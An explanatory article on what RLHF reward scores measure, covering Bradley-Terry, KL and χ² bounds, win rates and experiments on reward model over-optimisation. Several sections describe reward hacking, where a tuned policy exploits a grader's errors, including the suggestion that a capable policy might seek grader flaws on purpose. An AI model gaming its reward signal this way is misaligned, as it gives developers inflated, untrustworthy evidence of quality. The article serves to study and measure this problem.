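# Reward scores, human comparisons and LLM judges as measures of a language model's quality

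## What does the reward score of a tuned model measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt and draws one of them. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. The resulting model is fluent but often unhelpful or unsafe as an assistant, so developers then tune it towards responses that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from their judgements to give any response a number, called the reward score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

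The average reward score normally rises during tuning because tuning is designed to raise it. Whether the rise also shows that the model has improved depends on what the score measures, which depends on how developers obtain it.

### From human comparisons to a tuned model

The language model being tuned is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before this round of tuning, and it has usually already had some training on answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for which a team of about 40 contractors supplied the human data. The project used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for comparing responses and 31,000, with no human labels, for the final optimisation.

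A comparison is one judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Each judgement is relative to the responses shown, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that all of them may be wrong, in which case the annotator is only choosing the less bad one.

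From the comparisons developers train the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the layer that predicts words. There are two common ways of optimising a policy against it. Best-of-n leaves the language model itself alone: the reference policy writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and what they maximise is

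average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL is a measure of how far the policy has moved (defined below) and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied this pipeline to summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The penalty can be very light. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper, the coefficient was 0.001, so that a movement of 100 units cost the policy only 0.1 of reward.

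The proxy reward is the score that the policy is optimised against. The gold reward is the standard that the proxy is meant to track, usually human preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They could then measure both rewards for any response without human labelling, and see them diverge as optimisation continued.

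### What a difference in score means

The link between scores and human choices is almost always the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt. The model is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88% and a difference of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

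Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss, which widens the score differences that agree with the labels and shrinks or reverses those that don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences of reward.

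The difference between two responses' scores therefore predicts the logarithm of the odds that people will choose one over the other. The Anthropic paper checked such predictions against its crowdworkers' choices. The predictions of a reward model trained only on helpfulness data matched those choices very well, and those of one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The check covered responses like those in the training data. The reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both responses scored highly.

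The formula also makes an assumption that real preferences need not satisfy. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no assignment of scores fits all three rates. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists reasons to expect such misfits, including that preferences shift with context and framing and that helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste have to be compressed into one number.

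### Why the score has no zero

Now add to every score an amount c that depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt,

[r(A) + c] − [r(B) + c] = r(A) − r(B).

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a question changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a cooking question scores of 1 and 0, and two answers to a legal question scores of 3 and 1. It predicts that people will prefer the first cooking answer 73% of the time and the first legal answer 88% of the time. The average of the four scores is 1.25. Adding 10 to the cooking scores and subtracting 4 from the legal ones raises the average to 4.25 but leaves both predictions the same. More comparisons couldn't show a developer which version is right, because both predict the same preferences.

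The choice of zero for the reward score does not affect tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states in two lemmas that reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. The choice does change the average score, and researchers have set the zero differently. The Reddit study shifted its scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, the InstructGPT team did the same with its contractors' demonstrations, and Gao and colleagues set the initial policy to 0. A score of 2 therefore means 2 above a human-written text in one paper and 2 above the untuned model in another.

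A single shift of this kind also doesn't determine the offsets of individual prompts. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns that a reward model may give 1 to a response to one request and 100 to a response to another, and that this doesn't imply the second is better. The same paper cautions against comparing the size of differences across prompts. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whatever the prompt. The paper's caution therefore goes further than Bradley–Terry does, but it is fair for any reward model whose calibration nobody has checked.

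Average scores from different reward models therefore cannot be compared, and changing the prompts can move the average even if the language model stays the same. The difference between two policies' averages is still meaningful when the same reward model scores both on the same prompts, because each prompt's offset enters both averages and cancels. If a tuned policy averages 2.6 on 500 prompts and its reference policy averages 1.1 on the same 500, the gain of 1.5 would be the same under any choice of offsets. However, it is still only a gain in proxy reward.

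### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually plot that gain against the distance the policy has travelled to achieve it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of log [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

where y runs over responses drawn from the policy, and policy(y) and reference(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. If each response that the policy now writes has become twice as likely as it was, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

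The KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n, a formula that follows from ranks alone. Ranking all the responses that the reference policy might write by score gives each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws lands below u with probability u^n, so best-of-n is n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw to return a response at percentile u. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns gives the formula. The result is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 nats for n = 1,000 and still only about 10 nats for n = 60,000. For comparison, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) puts best-of-64 at 3.17 nats and reports 0.55 nats between GPT-3 and a version fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

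Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had assumed it was exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is reasonable to assume for long answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

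The derivation doesn't depend on how good the reward model is, so choosing the alphabetically first of 16 responses would also move the policy 1.84 nats. KL divergence measures how far the policy moved, but not whether it improved. It is also a poor way to compare methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

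### Selecting, training and reporting

Developers use the score to choose among responses, to train the policy, and to report how good the policy is. Choosing is the least demanding use, because best-of-n works if the score ranks the responses to one prompt in roughly the right order. Cubing every score would not change which response is selected. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between scores also matters, because the algorithm balances them against the KL penalty. In either case, adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt has no effect.

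Reporting quality requires everything that selecting responses does, and more. Readers can compare reports only if their scores share a common zero, which reward scores lack. The score also has to be accurate in absolute size on the tuned policy's own responses. Optimisation favoured those responses for scoring highly, so errors that overrate a response are over-represented in the average. If best-of-16 returns a response that the reward model overrates by 2 points, the user may still get a better answer than a single draw would have given. The score has then worked as a selector, but a report would count those 2 points as quality.

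Early on, laboratories treated human judgments as a better measure of quality than the reward score. The InstructGPT team used the reward score to pick among versions of its supervised model, but its main metric was human labellers' ratings. The Anthropic paper says that higher rewards do not necessarily imply better performance, and that the rigorous way to check is to save copies of the policy during training and have crowdworkers compare them. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device" and recommends judging it by other means, including held-out accuracy, which is the share of unseen comparisons that it orders the same way as the labels.

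### Win rate

The usual alternative to the reward score is the win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better response to each, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The natural reference point is 50%, the score of two equally good models.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that the win rate is more than a convenient choice. They want an evaluation to rise, for any single pair of responses, with the probability that people prefer the model's response, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they actually occur. They prove that only the win rate meets both conditions, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. Average reward is one of these transformed versions only if Bradley–Terry holds, and even then it can rank models differently from the win rate. Suppose a perfect reward model scores the tuned policy's response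 8 higher than the reference policy's on a quarter of the prompts and 1 lower on the rest. The average gain is 1.25, which a reader might convert to a win rate of 78%. The true win rate is 45%, so people would more often prefer the reference policy's responses even though the tuned policy has the higher average score.

A win rate depends on the opponent. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. In the Reddit study, people compared models' summaries with human-written ones. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. Judges can also reward the wrong thing, such as length. Part of the tuned models' advantage in the Reddit study came from writing longer summaries,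 and controlling for length reduced that advantage by about 5 percentage points.

The other drawback of a win rate is that it needs new comparisons for every new policy, whereas a reward model only has to be run on the policy's responses. The Anthropic paper describes collecting comparisons from people as slow and expensive, so many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person.

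## Why does the score become wrong as the model changes?

A reward model can predict people's choices well on responses like those in its training data and still give too high a score to the policy that developers tune against it. Tuning changes how often the policy writes each response but leaves the reward model unchanged.

Define the reward model's error on a single response as

e = proxy reward − gold reward

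with both rewards on the same scale. Suppose the reference policy has three answers to a question. It writes A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The reward model scores A and B correctly and overrates C by 2 points, so the average error is 0.2. After tuning, the policy writes A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. The error on each answer is the same as before, but the average error is now 1.0.

The calculation works for any number of responses. Write w(y) = policy(y) / reference(y) for the factor by which tuning has changed the probability of response y. This density ratio is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 5 for C. Averaging e over the tuned policy's responses gives the same result as averaging w × e over the reference policy's, and w itself averages 1 over the reference policy's responses. It follows that

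average e under policy − average e under reference = Cov(w, e)

where Cov is the covariance over the reference policy's responses. It is positive if the responses that tuning made more common tend to be the ones that the reward model overrates. The equation is exact, and it assumes only that the reference policy could have written every response that the tuned policy writes. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the covariance unchanged, so the reward score's lack of a zero does no harm here. For a set of prompts, the change in average error is the average of the prompts' covariances.

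### How much the average error can grow

A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of w² over the reference policy's responses, minus 1. Therefore

change in average error ≤ sd(e) × √χ².

In the example, the standard deviation of e is 0.6 and χ² is 1.78. The bound is 0.80, and so is the actual change.

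If the errors have tails like those of a Gaussian (a bell curve), the KL divergence gives a tighter bound:

change in average error ≤ sd(e) × √(2 KL).

The proof starts from the fact that, for every positive number λ, λ times the change in mean error is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(e − mean e)) under the reference policy. For a Gaussian error, that logarithm is λ² × sd(e)² / 2. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the inequality to the reward, to explain why reward tends to rise with the square root of the KL divergence and why no algorithm could beat that rate. The same proof works for the error. If the error has somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian, the bound gains a term proportional to the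 KL divergence.

For best-of-n, Mroueh gives (n−1)²/(2n−1) as an upper limit on χ². The table below applies both bounds to errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last two columns give the actual increase when all the reference policy's responses are equally good, so best-of-n selects on error alone. In one column the errors are Gaussian, and in the other the reward model overrates one response in 1,000 by 15.8 points and scores the rest correctly, which also gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

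| n | General bound (χ²) | Bound for Gaussian-like tails (KL) | Actual increase, Gaussian errors | Actual increase, rare large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3.51 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 1.72 | 1.62 | 10.0 |

The two bounds nearly agree at n = 4 but differ by a factor of more than six at n = 1,000 because of rare large errors. The system seldom gets a badly overrated response in 16 draws, but in 1,000 draws it gets one 63% of the time and always picks it. The KL bound of 1.72 doesn't apply to such errors, because for them the formula needs a constant of about 4.3, which is larger than the standard deviation.

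A developer who checks the reward model on ordinary responses may be unable to tell which column applies. A random sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no overrated ones, in which case the reward model would look perfect.

### Selection on noise

Even a harmless-looking error grows under selection. Suppose gold reward varies across the reference policy's responses as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reward model adds independent Gaussian noise of the same size. The response with the highest proxy reward is then probably both good and lucky. For independent Gaussians,

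expected gain in gold = gain in proxy × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

When the noise in the proxy reward has the same variance as the gold reward, half of the gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. Best-of-16 raises the average proxy reward by 1.25 and the average gold reward by 0.62, and best-of-1,000 raises them by 2.29 and 1.15. If the noise had only a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the share would be 80%.

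Researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean and Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. More selection still always brings better responses, and a developer who knew the fraction could correct the reported gain by multiplying it by that fraction, in this case one half.

Turning the proxy's scores into a win rate doesn't fix the problem. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy, judged by the reward used for selection, is at most n/(n+1). For n = 16 that is 94%, and any reward model will give about that figure if ties are rare, because the best of 16 draws usually beats a seventeenth. In the example above, the win rate would be a little over 80% if the gold reward decided the winner. If the reward model used for selection were pure noise, the win rate under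 the gold reward would be 50%.

### What it takes for quality to fall

In over-optimisation, gold reward falls while proxy reward still rises. Independent Gaussian noise can't explain this. Gold reward falls only if the average error grows faster than the average proxy reward.

In best-of-n, the effect of increasing n depends on how the average gold reward changes as proxy reward rises among the reference policy's responses. If that average never falls, a larger n cannot lower the expected gold reward. If gold reward does fall as n grows, then somewhere near the top of the proxy ranking, higher-scoring responses must be worse on average. Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n, because it can make responses common that the reference policy would almost never write.

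Such a reversal can happen when the reward model's errors grow outside its training data. Suppose an answer gains 1 point for each 100 words up to 300 words, and loses 1 point for each 100 words after that. If every answer in the training data has fewer than 300 words, a reward model that learns "1 point per 100 words" scores them all correctly. When the policy moves from 150-word answers to 500-word answers, its proxy reward rises from 1.5 to 5, while its gold reward falls from 1.5 to 1. If the reference policy never writes answers of that length, χ² and the KL divergence are both infinite, so neither bound is informative.

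A policy can also exploit a specific flaw in the score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. Cars optimised for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Trial and error is enough to find such a flaw, without any intent. A policy able to work out how its grader scores might look for flaws on purpose, and the grader's errors measured before tuning would then be a poor guide to the errors the policy exploited.

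### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against these problems. Whether it works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

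Their construction makes extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose the reference policy writes a response with a score above t with probability 1/t³. A score above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that writes such a response once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats, so the penalty is almost zero. If the probability fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, making these responses equally common would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

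This policy writes the same responses as the reference policy 99,999 times out of 100,000. It is therefore hardly better than the reference policy if the extreme scores come from error and gold reward is light-tailed (its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast). Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which proxy reward is unlimited but gold reward does not improve. The proof covers language models because each new word just extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response.

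They also prove a reassuring counterpart. If both gold reward and error are light-tailed, the two are independent, and gold reward has no upper limit, then gold reward grows without bound as developers weaken the penalty. The reason is visible in the formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective, which is proportional to

reference(y) × exp(proxy(y)/β) = reference(y) × exp(gold(y)/β) × exp(e(y)/β).

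When the error is independent of gold reward, the last factor does not change the distribution of gold reward. The policy therefore has the same average gold reward as if developers had optimised gold reward directly with the same β. However, the error makes the policy move further from the reference policy for the same improvement.

How far quality can fall depends largely on whether the proxy's errors are independent of gold reward. If they are, and a system accepts any response whose proxy reward clears a threshold, the accepted responses are never worse on average than the reference policy's. This holds for any error distribution, because a better response needs less overrating to clear the threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, and under some further technical conditions, their average advantage over the reference policy's responses shrinks to zero as the threshold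 rises.

A counterexample in the same paper shows that the reassuring result can fail even when the errors depend only slightly on gold reward. Gold reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right on responses whose gold reward is below −1 or above 1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the ordinary responses in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of gold reward. Accepting only responses with a proxy reward above 1 gives an average gold reward of 0.74, and raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to 0.34. This happens because an excellent response scores above 3 only if its gold reward is above 3, which is rare, whereas noise can raise an ordinary response's score above 3.

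Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model, Starling, gave roughly Gaussian scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores on 30,000 random strings of words and word fragments were ambiguous, though consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points despite moving more than 13 nats from the Llama model.

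These results suggest light tails but do not prove them. A sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about responses that occur once in a million samples, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error, because there was no gold reward to compare it with. The theorem also does not show that training would find the harmful policies it describes, only that the KL penalty would not rule them out.

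If real reward models are light-tailed, the drops in quality that Gao and colleagues measured need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment depended on gold reward, perhaps because responses with large errors share features that people dislike. They also say the reward models used there may have had heavier tails than the open reward models.

Other theoretical work divides the possibilities in the same way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign regime, in which gold reward has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful, a weak regime in which optimisation becomes useless, and a strong regime in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the independence assumption and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of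 the effect when both tails are light. Their conclusion probably does not hold for every kind of dependence, because the counterexample above has light tails and a very different outcome from the independent case. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with light-tailed gold reward and heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation does occur.

### Proxies that correlate with quality

Laidlaw and colleagues start with the correlation r between proxy and gold reward over the reference policy's responses, a quantity that developers could estimate. They count a reward function as a proxy if r is positive, and they define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less gold reward than the reference policy did. Under this definition of a proxy, the reward function can be wrong by any amount on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

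Their main theorem gives a minimum for the gain in gold reward. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy,

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

This follows from the same argument as the general bound on the error. The proxy splits into a part proportional to gold reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most the remainder could have contributed to the proxy's gain, so any gain beyond that must have come from gold reward.

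For best-of-n, the guarantee requires a higher correlation r as n grows. If proxy rewards are Gaussian, best-of-16 raises proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and the guaranteed minimum is above zero only if r exceeds about 0.76. Best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24 standard deviations, and r must exceed about 0.99. A reward model with independent noise as large as the variation in gold reward has a correlation of 0.71, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement in either case, even though gold reward rises at every n. The theorem can show that a policy has improved, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that it has become worse.

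Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that developers should penalise χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the average that defines KL divergence, but 999 to the one that defines χ², so a χ² penalty is far harsher on responses that the reference policy hardly ever wrote. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for people and provided the "gold" reward. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Using either penalty clearly mattered, but the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers also found that a policy could exploit the larger reward model if they optimised against it hard enough.

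The authors acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the penalised policy will improve on the reference policy. The theorem also requires χ², which is hard to estimate for long responses. If tuning changes the choice of each word by a χ² of 0.05, independently over 200 words, the KL divergences add up to about 5 nats, while the values of 1 + χ² multiply to about 17,000. With an error standard deviation of 0.5, the KL bound on the change in average error is 1.6 and the χ² bound is 66.

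### Low training error and shifted prompts

Collecting more comparisons lowers the reward model's error on its training distribution, but no fixed level of training error is low enough to make the score safe to optimise for every policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain useless response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 100 points but makes no other mistake. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error size, is only 0.1. Held-out accuracy would be practically perfect, because the response would appear in only about two of every million comparisons. Yet a policy optimised without a penalty would write nothing else. Its regret, meaning how far its gold reward falls short of the best achievable, would be as large as the task allows. The same failure could occur with a training error of 0.01, since the reward model could overrate a response 100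 times rarer by the same 100 points.

A guarantee therefore has to combine training error with a limit on how far the policy moves. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

|average error under the tuned policy| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square training error.

Here χ² measures how much the tuned policy's prompts and responses in use differ from those in the reward model's training data. Unlike the covariance, this bound limits the whole average error, not just the change in it. Tang and colleagues then show that √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of two factors, one for prompt shift and one for policy shift. Prompt shift means that users ask different things from the people who supplied the training prompts, and policy shift means that the policy answers the same prompts differently.

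Suppose legal questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 10% of those in use, with the other prompts in unchanged proportions. The factor for prompt shift is then 1.35. The factor for policy shift is 2.87 for best-of-16. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the training error is 0.1, the average error could reach 0.29 from policy shift alone and 0.39 from both shifts. Labelling more legal questions would reduce the prompt-shift factor but not the policy-shift factor. For best-of-1,000, the policy-shift factor is 22.4 and the bound on the average error exceeds 1, which is no use to a developer because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

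The paper also separates these shifts from sampling error, the uncertainty from scoring a limited number of prompts and responses. Scoring more of them reduces sampling error but not the reward model's own error, so a score averaged over a million prompts can be very precise and still be wrong.

The result rests on assumptions that are hard to check for a real language model. It requires rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but most reward models have no such limits. It also requires χ² to be finite. The policy factor takes the worst case over all labelled prompts, so one prompt on which the policy has changed greatly can make the bound useless. Tang and colleagues point out that developers usually can't observe the training error, because it is the distance from the gold reward and preference labels record only which of two responses won. The main text reports no experiments that measure these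 factors for an actual model. According to Tang and colleagues, a concurrent analysis by Li and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that the reward is a linear function of a response's features.

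## How far do reward and quality part in experiments?

The bounds above allow anything from a modest overestimate to a collapse in quality. To see what happens in real language models, researchers have to optimise a policy against a reward model and measure the quality of its responses at many points during optimisation.

Gao and colleagues published the first extensive measurements of this kind. They used a large reward model in place of people because human labels would have cost too much. Neighbouring points on a curve differ little in quality, so telling them apart takes many judgements. Distinguishing a win rate of 60% from one of 62%, at two standard errors, takes about 4,800 comparisons for each policy. One curve of 20 points would need almost 100,000 comparisons, and the study needed many curves.

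### The synthetic experiment

The InstructGPT project's reward model supplied the gold reward, which the researchers scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In each synthetic comparison, they labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They trained the proxies on 90,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. In most runs the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

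The paper shows which answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" scored highest on a proxy with only 12 million parameters. The best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of both 100 and 1,000 draws was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward, 0.90, but a lower gold reward, −0.34.

Gold scores for a single question jump about, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

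best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

with separate values of a and b for each method and each proxy. The coefficient a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how strongly further optimisation eats into the improvement. The researchers found these formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope there is infinite.

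Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold rewards well, which is a stricter test than fitting data they already had. They also tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting its coefficients on the early part of the curves and extrapolating, but they had already seen the later part when they chose that formula.

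### Where quality peaks

For best-of-n, the gold curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, a/(2b), as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × exp(a/b − 1).

The table below shows a best-of-n case with illustrative coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.2. The proxy reward is assumed to be 1.2 × d, because proxy rewards in the experiment grew roughly in proportion to d.

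| n | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 1.16 |

At n = 16, an evaluator who saw only the proxy column would correctly conclude that the responses had improved, but would overstate the gain by about 65%. Between n = 16 and n = 1,400, the proxy gain would almost double, while the actual gain grew by about a quarter. At n = 60,000, the evaluator would report the best result so far, although quality had already started to fall. A straight proxy curve would not show that the gold reward had peaked. The real proxy curves were not perfectly straight, but Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that predicted them satisfactorily.

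With these coefficients, the gold reward would return to its starting level only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe in practice, if only because it is so inefficient. Reinforcement learning can go much further. With the coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.4, again chosen for illustration, its gold reward peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats and falls back to zero at 148 nats.

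### What moves the peak

Over-optimisation was milder with larger reward models. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy size, while b fell as the proxy grew. Because b appears inside an exponential, a small change in it has a large effect. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

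Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to failures outside the proxy's training distribution, and they interpret the fall in b as improved robustness. They attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy curve to selection on noise. If b does come from distribution shift, new comparisons of the current policy's outputs should help. They calculate that covering a distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final gold reward. In the example, two rounds instead of one would add 1.24 at the old peak. They did not test the assumptions behind this calculation, which are that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

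The larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster when the researchers optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. It started out better and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. This is only partly reassuring, because two sizes are too few to establish a trend and neither model could have worked out how its grader scored.

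At any given distance from the initial policy, the widely used KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. An evaluator comparing penalised and unpenalised runs on proxy reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalty improved the model. The penalty stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

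KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning because it grows so differently in each. Best-of-n always stays close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports that labellers judged the two methods to be of similar quality when their average rewards were equal, even though the reinforcement learning policies had moved further from the starting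 model.

### Evidence from human raters

The Reddit study had also run a smaller version of this experiment two years earlier, with human judgments as the gold standard. It used reinforcement learning to optimise several policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty to get different amounts of optimisation. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

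Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the policies with higher predicted win rates were the ones people liked less. An evaluator relying on the predictions would have chosen one of the worst policies. One policy had moved 250 nats, whereas penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies that had moved 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. The project's two final models had moved 18 and 14 nats. The experiment is direct evidence that over-optimisation happens with human preferences, though it used one early reward model and summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

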